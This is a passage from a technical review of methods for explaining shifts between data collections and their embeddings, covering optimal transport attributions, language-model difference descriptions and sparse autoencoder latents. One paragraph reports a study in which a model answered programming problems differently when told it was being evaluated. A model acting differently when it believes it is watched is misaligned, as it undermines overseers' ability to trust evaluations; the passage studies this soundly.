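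Kulinski and Inouye applied this method to age, education and income in the 1994 US census, with men as the source and women as the target. Overall, the share of people earning more than $50,000 was about 20 percentage points lower among women. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women. They suggest that a programme against inequality could focus on this group. But the clustering used income as well as age and education, so the men in this cluster are there partly because they earned a lot. The gap probably overstates the difference between men and women of the same age and education.

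Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, found a more basic problem. They used a k-cluster map on census data to explain the difference between people with low and high incomes. The map explained 87% of the shift, but partly by changing the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low-income people. They then looked for a map that also worked well within each sex. The new map changed education and age instead, and explained 86.6%. The two maps have nearly the same PercentExplained, but a policymaker would draw very different conclusions from them.

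The explanations were also unstable. In one case, a small change to the source data switched a cluster's explanation from "three years younger" to "six years younger, and male instead of female".

For images, Stein and colleagues tried to avoid unreadable coordinates by working with captions. One model captioned each image, a k-cluster map added or removed words, and an image generator drew the edited captions. They then measured PercentExplained on embeddings from ResNet-50, an image classifier. For a shift between two sets of mammals, the ordinary map turned antelopes into porcupines by removing "horns" and adding "spiky". A version that tried to keep hooved mammals and rodents separate turned the antelopes into horses. The ordinary map explained 4.5% of the embedding shift, and the second version explained 12.3%. On the worse-scoring of the two animal groups, they scored −16.6% and −4.7%,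 which means the edited images were further from the target than the originals. The word edits were easy to read but captured little of the change in the embedding space.

### Showing pairs of images

Kulinski and Inouye also tested their suggestion of showing people each image next to a version altered by a neural network. They first tried this on images of three handwritten digits, where the middle digit was even in the source and odd in the target. The difference is hard to spot in two grids of 25 images, but within each pair only the middle digit changed. The network's design made it easier to change only that digit, because it reserves a separate set of coordinates for whatever distinguishes the two collections.

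A more realistic test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals. Unpaired slides only hinted that the hospitals stained tissue differently. The pairs clearly showed that each hospital had its own consistent level of staining, which was mostly light at the first hospital. Kulinski and Inouye also trained a classifier to recognise the hospital and made heat maps of the regions it relied on, but these gave no useful insight.

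Staining mainly affects colour, which such networks change easily. The same type of network did much worse on larger changes in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photos. It could turn blond hair brown, but it left the hair in place when the target was bald people. Someone looking at those pairs might conclude that baldness had nothing to do with the shift. Kulinski and Inouye call such gaps "unknown unknowns". A user can tell from a low PercentExplained that something is missing, but not from an incomplete set of pairs.

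Kulinski and Inouye's experiment with coloured digits was their closest approach to the problem of uninterpretable embeddings. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short vectors and can turn vectors back into images. The source images had yellowish digits on light backgrounds, and the target images had redder digits, darker backgrounds, or both. The researchers fitted a three-cluster map to the 60-dimensional vectors, then turned points along each cluster's path back into images. One cluster seemed to show the digit darkening, another the background, and the third both.

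The explanation matches the planted differences, but the changes in the images were faint, and Kulinski and Inouye chose three clusters because they knew there were three kinds of change. They admit the explanation is "likely only interpretable because we know the ground truth". The method also requires a decoder that turns vectors back into images, and encoders such as CLIP's don't come with one.

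### Dividing up the distance

A full optimal transport map in hundreds of dimensions is too complicated for a person to read, and Naumann's *Towards XAI for Optimal Transport* treats it as a black box itself. Naumann and colleagues developed WaX, which explains the Wasserstein distance instead. It calculates how much each sample and each coordinate contributes to the distance.

WaX first solves the optimal transport problem, which gives a weight γ_kl for each pair of a source point x_k and a target point y_l. It then holds these weights fixed and writes the distance as a network with two layers:

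z_kl = ‖x_k − y_l‖

W₂ = √(Σ γ_kl z_kl²)

The first layer measures the distance between the points in each pair, and the second combines these distances. WaX then works backwards, using rules adapted from a method for explaining neural networks. It divides W₂ among the pairs in proportion to γ_kl z_kl², then divides each pair's amount among the coordinates in proportion to their squared differences. Coordinate i therefore receives

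R_i = (1/W₂) Σ γ_kl (x_ki − y_li)²

where x_ki is coordinate i of x_k. These amounts add up to W₂ exactly. For the mean shift of (2, 1), they are 80% and 20% of the distance, and after the rotation they are 50% each. WaX has the same dependence on axes as k-sparse maps, and for the glasses shift the correct answer would be 768 equal shares.

To test whether the attributions are faithful to the distance, Naumann and colleagues ranked the coordinates by R_i. They recomputed the distance with only the top-ranked coordinates, and again with those coordinates removed. If the ranking is good, the distance is large with only the top-ranked coordinates and small without them. Across six datasets and five versions of the Wasserstein distance, WaX had the best score or came within 0.01 of it in all 30 comparisons.

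The margins were often small. For the ordinary distance on 70 protein measurements in mice, WaX scored 1.50, compared with 1.49 for removing one coordinate at a time and 0.92 for ranking by mean difference. But WaX was about 46 times faster than the removal method, which has to solve a new transport problem for every coordinate and could need hundreds for embeddings.

### Known movements

An attribution can accurately explain the distance between two distributions even when that distance misrepresents how the data moved. Naumann and colleagues tested for this using data where they knew where each point had moved.

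The most relevant data came from PLISM, a collection of tissue patches that each appear with different stains. Three pathology models embedded two differently stained versions of each patch, which gave every patch a known before and after vector. The true movement of a coordinate was its average squared change. WaX received source vectors from some patches and target vectors from others, so its input contained no true pairs. The score was the cosine similarity between the true and estimated lists of movements, where 1 means the proportions match exactly.

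| Pathology model | Coordinates | WaX | Mean difference | Squared classifier weights | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciga-ResNet | 512 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 768 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| UNI | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The last column gives the score for assuming, without looking at the data, that every coordinate moved equally. This assumption scores 0.83 for UNI, so a score in the 0.80s is not impressive on this measure. WaX scores 0.99, which is good evidence that it can recover movements in a real embedding space with about a thousand dimensions.

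The test suits the method because a new stain affects every patch and leaves the tissue unchanged, whereas in the glasses example only a fifth of people look different. The score also measures only the total movement of each coordinate, so errors in individual pairs could cancel out. The output is a list of unnamed dimensions, so a pathologist who saw the 1,024 numbers for UNI would learn nearly perfectly how much each dimension moved, but not that the stain had changed.

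Results on sensor data were more mixed. Here the source might be readings at 7 a.m. and the target readings at 9 a.m., with true pairs coming from the same day. On data from a low-energy house, WaX scored between 0.51 and 0.81, depending on the time gap. Mean differences scored 0.28 to 0.54, and squared classifier weights scored 0.06 to 0.26. The low classifier scores fit the earlier point that the direction separating two sets may not be the direction of movement.

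On household electricity data, however, equal shares beat WaX at every time gap. With a two-hour gap, equal shares scored 0.90 and WaX scored 0.86. A version of WaX that dropped the optimal pairing and matched every source point equally with every target point scored higher than both, at 0.94, so the least-movement assumption evidently made the answer worse. Naumann and colleagues say that WaX interprets the Wasserstein distance and does not directly describe the true movement, so the distance's flaws carry over into the explanation. They also found that attributions varied more between resamples when a dataset had many columns and few rows, and they recommend resampling to reveal this.

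Coordinates can be useful to an engineer even when nobody knows what they represent. Naumann and colleagues took photos of ten types of object from four sources, including Amazon and a webcam, and embedded them with several networks. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most to the distance between two sources, after adjusting for their variance. This made it easier to classify objects from one source using examples from the other.

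### From directions to words

An extension called U-WaX chooses its own axes. It takes the displacements between paired points and looks for perpendicular directions in which they are large. If the user asks for a single direction, the answer is the leading eigenvector of

Σ γ_kl (x_k − y_l)(x_k − y_l)ᵀ

In the Gaussian example every displacement is (2, 1), so U-WaX finds that direction and assigns it 100% of the distance, however we rotate the original axes. Stretching an axis could change the answer, because it changes the distances. When looking for several directions, the user can give extra weight to large displacements. This favours directions in which a few pairs move a long way, which helps separate changes that affect different parts of the data.

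Naumann and colleagues used U-WaX to compare CelebA with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), another collection of face photos. They embedded 10,000 photos from each with CLIP. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, they could search the 20,000 most frequent English words for those closest to each direction.

One direction accounted for about 26% of the distance. The words closest to it included "actresses" and women's names, along with "congressman", "grandfather" and the names of male politicians. Naumann and colleagues conclude from the words and photos that LFW has fewer young women. This is plausible, but the same words also fit a shift from entertainers to politicians. Sex, age and occupation probably vary together in these collections, and a list of nearby words can't separate them.

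Naumann and colleagues then found 100 directions that together accounted for 84% of the distance, and presented three. One was close to "eyewear" and linked faces without glasses to similar faces with them. Another was close to "tennis", "wimbledon" and "serena", and its LFW photos included rackets and tennis outfits. The third was close to "couples", and its LFW photos showed more than one person. This last difference may partly reflect how tightly the photos in each collection were cropped, although the team cropped the LFW photos to reduce the background.

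It is encouraging that the photos and words agree in all three cases. But there is no ground truth here as there was for PLISM, and three directions chosen for display are weak evidence about the other 97. The word search returns a closest word even when none fits. It also ranks words by the absolute value of the similarity, so "eyewear" alone doesn't show whether glasses became more or less common. Counting the glasses in both collections would test that direction, and similar checks of the others would show how often the words are right.

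### Learning the distance from observed movements

When least movement is the wrong assumption, a few known movements can help to correct it. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, propose a method called ReshapeOT that learns the distance from pairs the investigator has observed. It averages (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over these pairs to get a matrix Σ, then replaces the ordinary squared distance with

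d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y)

where I is the identity matrix. Movement in the observed directions becomes cheaper, by an amount that depends on η.

In the earlier four-point example, optimal transport matched the points vertically because the total squared distance was 8, compared with 18 for the horizontal pairs. Suppose we have observed one real movement of (3, 0). With η = 1, the formula divides squared horizontal distances by 10. The horizontal total falls to 1.8 while the vertical total stays at 8, so optimal transport now matches the points horizontally.

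The test of known pairs used the data from the low-energy house, with slightly different preprocessing from the WaX tests. For a one-hour gap, five known pairs raised the similarity between the estimated and true movements from 0.69 to 0.89 and reduced the average error in each point's estimated destination from 0.25 to 0.06. One pair reduced the error to 0.20. Shuffling the five pairs so that each source had the wrong target removed most of the improvement. For a six-hour gap, shuffled pairs gave larger errors than no pairs.

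The formula applies the same discount everywhere in the space, so it doesn't suit a rotation, which moves points in different places in different directions. For two crescent-shaped clouds rotated by 90 degrees, the average error was 1.33 with ordinary optimal transport and 1.06 with the formula, using 40 known pairs. A kernel version, which lets the discount vary from place to place, reduced the error to 0.10.

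Naumann and colleagues also used the kernel version to reconstruct autumn bird migration in North America from weekly snapshots of where birds were. In the routes from ordinary optimal transport, many birds flew east or west. After the researchers added the tracks of four birds, the reconstructed routes ran mostly from north to south. They judged whether the routes looked plausible but did not report an error rate.

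None of these tests used a neural network's embeddings. ReshapeOT is unnecessary after an encoder change because the true pairs are already known. After a data shift, an investigator could create pairs, for example by photographing some people with and without glasses. But this requires guessing that glasses matter, and the pairs would then make the method favor movement along the glasses direction. It might match people without glasses to people with them even if the real change was something else. Naumann and colleagues similarly warn that pairs that don't represent the real shift can mislead the method.

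## Language-model descriptions, tested on collections with known differences

Transport methods start from the vectors and describe the shift in words only at the end, if at all. If an investigator still has the photos or texts behind the vectors, a language model can examine some of them and describe how the two collections differ. Large collections don't fit in one prompt, so most systems work in two steps. First, a model examines a few samples from each collection and proposes differences. Then a second model checks each proposal against many more samples, and the system ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two collections.

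### Propose and check, on text

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each collection and asked it to complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. They picked some of the texts with a source-versus-target classifier, so that the prompt would show typical differences. Repeating this with other texts gave 60 proposals. To check a proposal s, a question-answering model looked at 400 random pairs, each with one source text and one target text, and judged which text fitted s better. The score is

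CA(s) = share of pairs in which the target text fits s better

where 50% means that s does not separate the collections at all.

The test used 54 classification datasets that already had human descriptions of the difference between their two classes. The researchers compared these descriptions with each system's top five answers, without knowing which system had produced them. The best system used the largest GPT-3, fine-tuned on examples of the task. At least one of its five answers had the same meaning as a human description in 31 datasets and a similar meaning in 10 more, or 76% in total. A smaller fine-tuned model reached 61%, and the same smaller model without fine-tuning or the checking step reached 7%.

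One of the comparison systems could propose only the 302 descriptions that Zhong and colleagues had written for fine-tuning. Its best answer was right or close in 10 datasets, unrelated in 23, and correlated with the truth in 21. For example, "people need shelter" is correlated with "there is an earthquake". So if the right description isn't among the proposals, the checking step may well choose a correlated one instead.

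The human descriptions were sometimes wrong too. Several papers had used one of the datasets to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries, which matches how the dataset's creators had collected the sentences.

A follow-up paper, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), made the test harder by planting two differences between the collections. In one example, the first collection is in English and mostly about sport, and the second is in French and mostly about art. The user asks how the topics differ, so "is in English" is true but counts as wrong. Across 300 such problems, GPT-4 gave the right answer 27% of the time when it had the user's goal and the checking step. Accuracy was 15% without the goal,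 8% without the check and 5% without either.

The 27% is not comparable with the earlier 76%, since the system was allowed one answer instead of five, and that answer had to be equivalent to the planted one. The result still matters for explaining embedding shifts, because two real collections differ in many ways and only the differences that moved the vectors are relevant. A language model that reads only the texts cannot identify those differences, and a user who has seen only a test statistic cannot specify them.

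### VisDiff and its benchmark

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the procedure to images in a system called VisDiff. One model captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes ten differences. VisDiff does this three times with fresh samples, then uses CLIP to measure how similar every image in both sets is to each proposed phrase. The phrase's score is its AUROC, the probability that a random target image is more similar to the phrase than a random source image is. A significance test removes proposals that don't separate the sets.

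For the glasses shift, a perfect glasses detector would have an AUROC of 0.6, because the share of wearers rises by 20 percentage points and half of that gap is added to the chance level of 0.5. With 1,000 photos in each collection, chance alone moves the score by only about 0.013, so the check removes most of the false leads that come from looking at 20 photos at a time.

The check does not remove correlated traits. In the earlier version of the example where glasses were more common among older people, the share of over-50s rose from 50% to about 57%. A perfect detector of age would score about 0.53, which is significant, so "older people" would pass. That description would rank below "people wearing glasses" if CLIP recognised both traits equally well. But if CLIP scored a wearer above a non-wearer only 60% of the time, glasses would score 0.52 and "older people" would rank first.

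To measure accuracy, Dunlap and colleagues built 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers collected the top 100 Bing image results for each sentence. An easy pair is dogs playing in a park and cats playing in a park, a medium one is SUVs and sedans, and a hard one is people practising yoga and people meditating in the same mountain setting. The other 37 pairs came from existing datasets and mostly differ in style, such as sketches and photographs. GPT-4 graded each answer as right, partly right or wrong, and partly right answers earned half a point.

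The table gives the average score of the top-ranked answer for three ways of making proposals, all with CLIP as the check.

| What the proposer works from | Style pairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (VisDiff) | 78% | 88% | 75% | 61% |
| The images themselves, in one grid | 86% | 95% | 75% | 57% |
| The difference between mean embeddings | 68% | 48% | 13% | 12% |

VisDiff scored 80% on the hard pairs, based on the best of its top five answers. Without the CLIP check, its scores on those pairs fell to 54% for the first answer and 68% for the best of five.

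GPT-4 wrote most of the differences, proposed the answers and graded them, so the benchmark may favour the kinds of difference that GPT-4 tends to generate. Human checks reduce this worry. On 200 answers, GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.80 with the average grade from four people. Annotators who looked through the images judged 96% of the reference descriptions correct. Only 76% matched a difference that the annotator had written independently, so the task seems hard for people too.

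Some of VisDiff's descriptions of real collections were better supported by other evidence than others. When Dunlap and colleagues compared images from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, VisDiff generated the hypothesis that the newer version's images more often had frames or borders. An edge detector then found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older one's. This is good evidence because the detector doesn't use captions or CLIP.

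The evidence was weaker for ImageNetV2, a newer test set on which models trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. VisDiff's top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram". The metadata show that the photos were uploaded to Flickr, so the phrase can at most describe a style. An Instagram style is plausible because the photos come from years when Instagram was growing quickly, but nobody tested whether that style lowers accuracy.

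### Searching the embedding space for words

The method in the last row of the table is the most direct attempt to describe an embedding shift in words. It subtracts the source's mean embedding from the target's and gives the result to a language model trained to describe image embeddings. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this works when one set has an attribute that the other lacks, because "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart". Subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves no such attribute. The glasses shift suits the method because it concerns the presence of one attribute, but the difference in means would be only a fifth as large as if everyone in the target wore glasses and nobody in the source did.

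Two earlier systems use embeddings to search a list of phrases. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) pairs each candidate sentence with its negation, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass", and subtracts one sentence's CLIP embedding from the other's to get a direction. It then projects every image onto that direction, runs a t-test comparing the projections from the two image collections, and ranks the sentences by p-value.

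One test used 100 pairs of image sets that differed in which objects appeared together. Among an average of 66 candidate sentences, a correct one ranked first 30% of the time and in the top five 63% of the time. A sentence counted as correct if it named the distinguishing object of either set, so random ranking would score roughly 3% and 15%. On a second dataset, with an average of only 14 candidates, the scores were 34% and 71%. Random ranking would put a correct sentence in the top five about 60% of the time on that dataset, so 71% is only about 11 points above chance. When thousands of candidates written by GPT-2 were added and synonyms counted as correct, a correct sentence ranked first 39% of the time on the first dataset and 25% on the second.

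Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for groups of inputs on which a classifier makes mistakes. In one example, a classifier that detects birds also reports birds in pictures of empty sky. Domino places the images in CLIP's space and clusters them by their embedding, their true label and the classifier's prediction, so that each cluster tends to contain one kind of error. It then names a cluster with the phrase t that maximises

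t · (mean of the cluster − mean of its most common class)

where t stands for the phrase's embedding.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The known problem groups were rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked something that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of error. The researchers warn that such a tool could give a false sense of security because it misses many groups.

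### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly kept the two steps but replaced the models. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) summarises each whole set as a graph of concepts before proposing differences. It did better than VisDiff's captions in five of six comparisons.

The most recent large test on images is in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026). It uses cutouts of individual cars, pedestrians and other objects, because a whole street scene contains too many things to compare. The method's first answer scored 73% on 180 pairs of sets from web searches. On 60 pairs from real driving datasets, where human annotations defined the difference, it scored 56% when the model was given images and 60% when it was given captions. Some of those differences are hard for people too, such as telling a parked car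 from a stopped car with a driver inside. Describing the difference between mean embeddings remained the worst method, scoring 33% on the web images and 20% on the annotated ones.

The scores on the easy, medium and hard web pairs were 84%, 75% and 59%, almost the same as VisDiff's three years earlier. The images and the grading model were different, so the similar scores don't show that progress has stopped. Truetsch and colleagues also used only models with downloadable weights, and stronger models might well do better.

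In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into checking descriptions of differences in text. They compare the answers two models give to the same prompts. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers on a topic and proposes a difference. Another scores how well the proposal matches a new answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer. The method keeps only proposals that pass a significance test corrected for testing many at once.

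Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas by adding an instruction to one copy of a model, then searched for each persona using prompts on 35 other topics. In every run, at least one topic led to a description of the planted persona. On average, only 65% of the topics did, while nearly 99% produced a description that passed the statistical test, so about a third of the validated descriptions did not match the planted persona. Pope and colleagues say that most of these named related but less specific traits. These descriptions also separated the two models less well, with an average AUC of 0.90 against 0.96 for the matching ones, but a user who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

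### Rare differences

If 1% of the target images contain something new, a sample of 20 misses it 82% of the time, and three such samples all miss it 55% of the time. The check can't recover a difference that isn't on the list of proposed phrases. Even if the right phrase is on the list, a perfect detector would score only 0.505, which is well within the range expected by chance with 1,000 images in each set.

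Truetsch and colleagues tested this by adding the same kind of irrelevant images to both sets. Accuracy stayed stable until about half of the images were irrelevant, then fell rapidly, and no method was reliable when relevant images were very rare. They give ambulances as an example of a rare difference that matters, since only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset are ambulances. Flora and colleagues likewise found that VisDiff did poorly when only a few per cent of the images differed.

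Showing the model more samples has had limited benefit. VisDiff improved with up to 20 captions per set and got worse with more. A newer model that received 100 images from each set and answered in one step lost accuracy faster than the two-step methods as the difference became rarer. Jiang and colleagues gave a language model batches of 1,000 texts that included a few with planted patterns, and whether it found the patterns depended on the order of the texts. Using a classifier to choose which samples to show the model, as the 2022 text system did, seems more promising.

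### Descriptions of differences that are not there

Truetsch and colleagues also shuffled pairs of sets together completely, so that no difference remained. The one-step method still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. The images still formed two recognisable groups, and the model apparently described the contrast between them, even though each group was now equally common in both sets. The two-step methods rarely made this mistake, because their check compares averages over the full sets.

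The check has its own errors. In the 2023 text study, a model estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of a budget airline than in reviews of its parent company, while human raters put the gap at 16 points. The raters checked 21 findings, of which 13 were statistically significant. Across those 13, the model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, which Zhong and colleagues call "informative yet unreliable". Human raters can also be wrong. The study found that women mention family more often than men when describing happy moments, and the researchers note that raters who associate women with family might see such mentions where there are none.

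Better checks take more money or computation. Having people rate those 21 findings, out of the 3,296 the system produced, cost about $1,500. Asking a model whether each of 30 phrases fits each of 10,000 images takes 300,000 questions, whereas CLIP needs to embed each image and phrase only once. Captioning every image is also expensive. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, for comparing the outputs of language models, methods that use only language models cost two to eight times as much as sparse autoencoders.

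### From the samples back to the vectors

These methods don't help when neither people nor language models can interpret the samples. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly solved this problem for recordings of brain activity by training an encoder on recordings paired with doctors' written reports. That approach requires many samples that someone has already interpreted, which Kulinski and Inouye's materials-science example lacks.

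Even a correct description of the samples may not explain the shift in their embeddings. VisDiff ranks phrases by how well they separate two sets in CLIP's space. If the shift occurred in another encoder's space, the difference VisDiff found may barely affect that encoder's embeddings. The choice of encoder mattered in the *Domino* tests on photographs, where a trained classifier's own activations were nearly 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's embeddings at isolating the problem groups.

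In at least one case, researchers tested whether a described difference affected a model. Using their 2022 system, Zhong and colleagues found that the spam messages in a popular dataset contained more links than the non-spam messages. They then gave ten of their own messages that contained links to a classifier trained on that dataset, and it classified all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it classified none as spam.

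A similar test would work for embeddings. If the proposed explanation is that more people wear glasses in the target photos, the investigator can label which photos show glasses, reweight the source photos to match the target's share of glasses wearers, and measure the distance between the two sets again in the original encoder's space. If the distance hardly falls, the description may be true of the photos but does not explain the shift. A large fall is weaker evidence, because the reweighting also changes correlated traits such as age. The benchmarks described above grade only the text of a description, so their accuracy figures don't show how often a description would pass this test.

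## Sparse autoencoder features, tested on planted differences

Language models that read 20 samples at a time often miss rare differences, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes little enough compute to run on every vector in both collections. It encodes every vector with the same dictionary of latents, so an investigator can count how often each latent is active before and after the shift.

### Counting latents

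The investigator encodes the source and the target with the same encoder and passes all the vectors through the same SAE. For each latent, they record either the share of inputs that activate it or the full distribution of its activation values. They then rank the latents by how much this differs between source and target, and read the labels of the top-ranked latents.

Here are three latents for the portrait photos, with 1,000 photos in each collection. As in the earlier version, older people wear glasses more often.

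| Label of the latent | Active in source | Active in target | Rise | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 0.047 bits |
| Older people | 50% | 57% | 7 points | 0.004 bits |
| Microphones | 0% | 5% | 5 points | 0.025 bits |

If a latent is active on a share p of the source and a share q of the target, its Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

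where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) explains that this equals the information the latent gives about which dataset an input came from. With collections of equal size, it is 0 bits if the two shares are the same, and 1 bit if the latent is active on all of one collection and none of the other.

Both measures rank glasses first, but only the divergence ranks microphones above older people, even though microphones show the smaller rise. It does so because a photo with a microphone must come from the target, whereas a photo of an older person is almost equally likely to come from either collection. This makes the divergence better suited to rare differences.

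The 7-point rise in older people is about three times its standard error, which would be convincing if the latent had been chosen in advance. But if an SAE had 65,536 latents that were all active on half the photos, and none had changed, more than 100 would show a gap this large by chance. Most real latents are active much less often, so fewer would show such a gap, but the investigator should still check the latents at the top of the list on fresh samples. The counts also don't show whether the share of older people rose only because more people wear glasses, which requires the reweighting test described earlier.

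### Differences between collections of text

Jiang and colleagues applied this method to text. A language model produces an activation vector for every token, so they used each latent's highest activation in a text to decide whether the latent was present. They ran texts written by people or other models through Llama 3.3 70B, the "reader" model, and passed its activations to an SAE with 65,536 latents.

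The method was tested on film descriptions that differed in genre and on answers that a model had given in different tones to the same questions. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five latents with the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

The SAE method often found the planted difference, but a much simpler method did about as well. In the simpler method, GPT-5 read both sets and described the main difference in one sentence, which scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. The judge was told to score the closest match when an answer listed several items, so the SAE method apparently had five attempts at each difference, compared with one for the simpler method.

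The reference answers were not always the best descriptions. To produce an "organized" tone, the researchers told a model to write its answers as a list of frequently asked questions. The top latent's label, "Q/A transition points in educational content", describes this change more precisely than "organized" does, but the judge gave it only half a point.

Jiang and colleagues added two steps for data with no known answer. A language model relabeled the top 200 latents and condensed the labels into at most ten hypotheses, then a judge model checked each hypothesis against every text. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other frontier models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

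Two baselines that used only language models gave similar results to the SAE method for Grok-4. In both, a model compared the answers to each prompt. One baseline then summarised the differences, and the other clustered them. Both found Grok-4's attention to ambiguity, with a difference of about 18 points, and the clustering baseline also found the 46-point difference in invitations. The results differed more for GPT-OSS-120B. Only the SAE method found that its answers contained corrupted characters, 35 points more often than any other model's, but it missed the added "TL;DR" summaries that the baselines found, a difference of about 17 points.

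The SAE method's hypotheses held up more often than the baselines' in comparisons of one model with nine others, and about equally often in comparisons between two sets of answers. It also saved the most tokens when comparing many models, using 3.5 million while the baselines used 25 to 28 million. It can reuse the latents it has computed for a model's answers, whereas the baselines have to process those answers again for each comparison. For a single pair of models, it used 0.7 million tokens and the baselines used 1.3 to 1.7 million. These totals count tokens processed by Llama 70B the same as those processed by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the savings in money could differ.

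An accurate description of a difference can still suggest the wrong cause. Jiang and colleagues gave 2,000 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it that it was being evaluated. Structured, step-by-step analysis was 22 points more common than without that statement. Telling the model that it was deployed in production also made step-by-step breakdowns 18 points more common. Much of the change may therefore come from adding any statement of this kind, rather than from the model working more carefully when it appears to be taking a test.

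### Rare differences between collections of images

Flora and colleagues' LatentDiff system applies the method to images. CLIP produces one vector per image, so there are no tokens to combine. LatentDiff compares histograms of each latent's activation values, ranks the latents by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and uses the difference in mean activation to tell which collection has more of the feature. It labels each latent with the nearest words in CLIP's space, chosen from 20,000 common English words. It also discards the 10% of latents that are most active across both collections, because these tend to represent what the collections have in common.

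Since the SAE may lack a latent for the real difference, LatentDiff also searches for telling images directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the collections and uses the output to estimate the density ratio

r(z) = p_target(z) / p_source(z)

which is how much more common a vector is in the target than in the source. In the glasses example, r is highest for people with glasses, so they come first. One model captions the ten most characteristic images from each collection, and GPT-5-mini describes how the captions differ. This is the earlier idea of showing people the photos that a classifier is most confident about, with language models in place of the people. The classifier typically trains in under 15 seconds, and results were already stable with three to five images per collection.

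Flora and colleagues built Noisy-Diff, a benchmark of rare differences. In one comparison, every image in both collections contains a dog. Some images in the first collection also contain a surfboard, which never appears in the second, and some in the second also contain a motorcycle, which never appears in the first. The planted object appears in roughly 5% to 50% of the images. The score is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the planted object's name and the system's answer.

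| Method | Average similarity | Correlation with rarity |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 | −0.230 |
| LatentDiff, SAE latents | 0.548 | −0.014 |
| LatentDiff, retrieved images | 0.468 | 0.018 |
| LatentDiff, both | 0.678 | not reported |

These averages come from 90 comparisons. A negative correlation means that a method did worse when the planted object was rarer. VisDiff's correlation is only about two standard errors from zero, but we would expect it from a method that captions random samples. The evidence that rarity matters little to the SAE method is stronger. Across 1,826 comparisons, grouped by the object that all the images share, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. LatentDiff was also faster, taking 0.96 hours compared with VisDiff's 5.4 on equivalent hardware.

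On VisDiff's own benchmark, where nearly every image shows the difference, LatentDiff's lead was smaller. It scored 0.82 to VisDiff's 0.70 on the easy pairs, 0.66 to 0.65 on the medium ones and 0.55 to 0.52 on the hard ones. The SAE therefore seems to help much more with finding rare differences than with recognising subtle ones.

Flora and colleagues also divided more than a million ImageNet images into two halves and removed a different category from each. The planted difference affected about 1% to 5% of each half. Embedding the images took about 10 hours on one H100 processor, after which each comparison took a few minutes. The average similarity was 0.41, lower than on the smaller benchmark. This may be because the images no longer share a subject, and because the correct answers are broad categories, such as "protective covering", that a single word may not match well. The size of the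 dataset probably doesn't explain the lower score, since the score stayed about the same as they increased the dataset from 200,000 images to a million.

### What a similarity of 0.55 means

In one comparison, the planted object was a horse and LatentDiff suggested "pasture", with a similarity of 0.58, slightly above the method's average. "Pasture" is a useful clue and may well be a real difference between the collections, but a user still doesn't know that the photos contain horses. The successes on ImageNet included "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective coverings.

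Exact matches were much less common than one might expect from the similarity scores. LatentDiff's first word was the planted one in 7.8% of cases, and one of its top five was in 23.9%. For GSCLIP, the earlier system that searches a list of phrases, the figures were 2.8% and 12.2% with the same 20,000 words. When LatentDiff was limited to 66 possible answers, its first choice was right 46% of the time. A user who already has a short list of possible changes can therefore expect much better results than one without such a list.

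The scoring also uses whichever of the top five SAE latents is closest to the planted answer, but a user would not know which of the five to believe. Extra candidates can raise the score considerably. The retrieved images scored 0.468 in the main comparison and 0.615 with five candidates. If VisDiff's 0.298 comes from a single answer, as the 0.468 apparently does, part of LatentDiff's lead comes from having more attempts.

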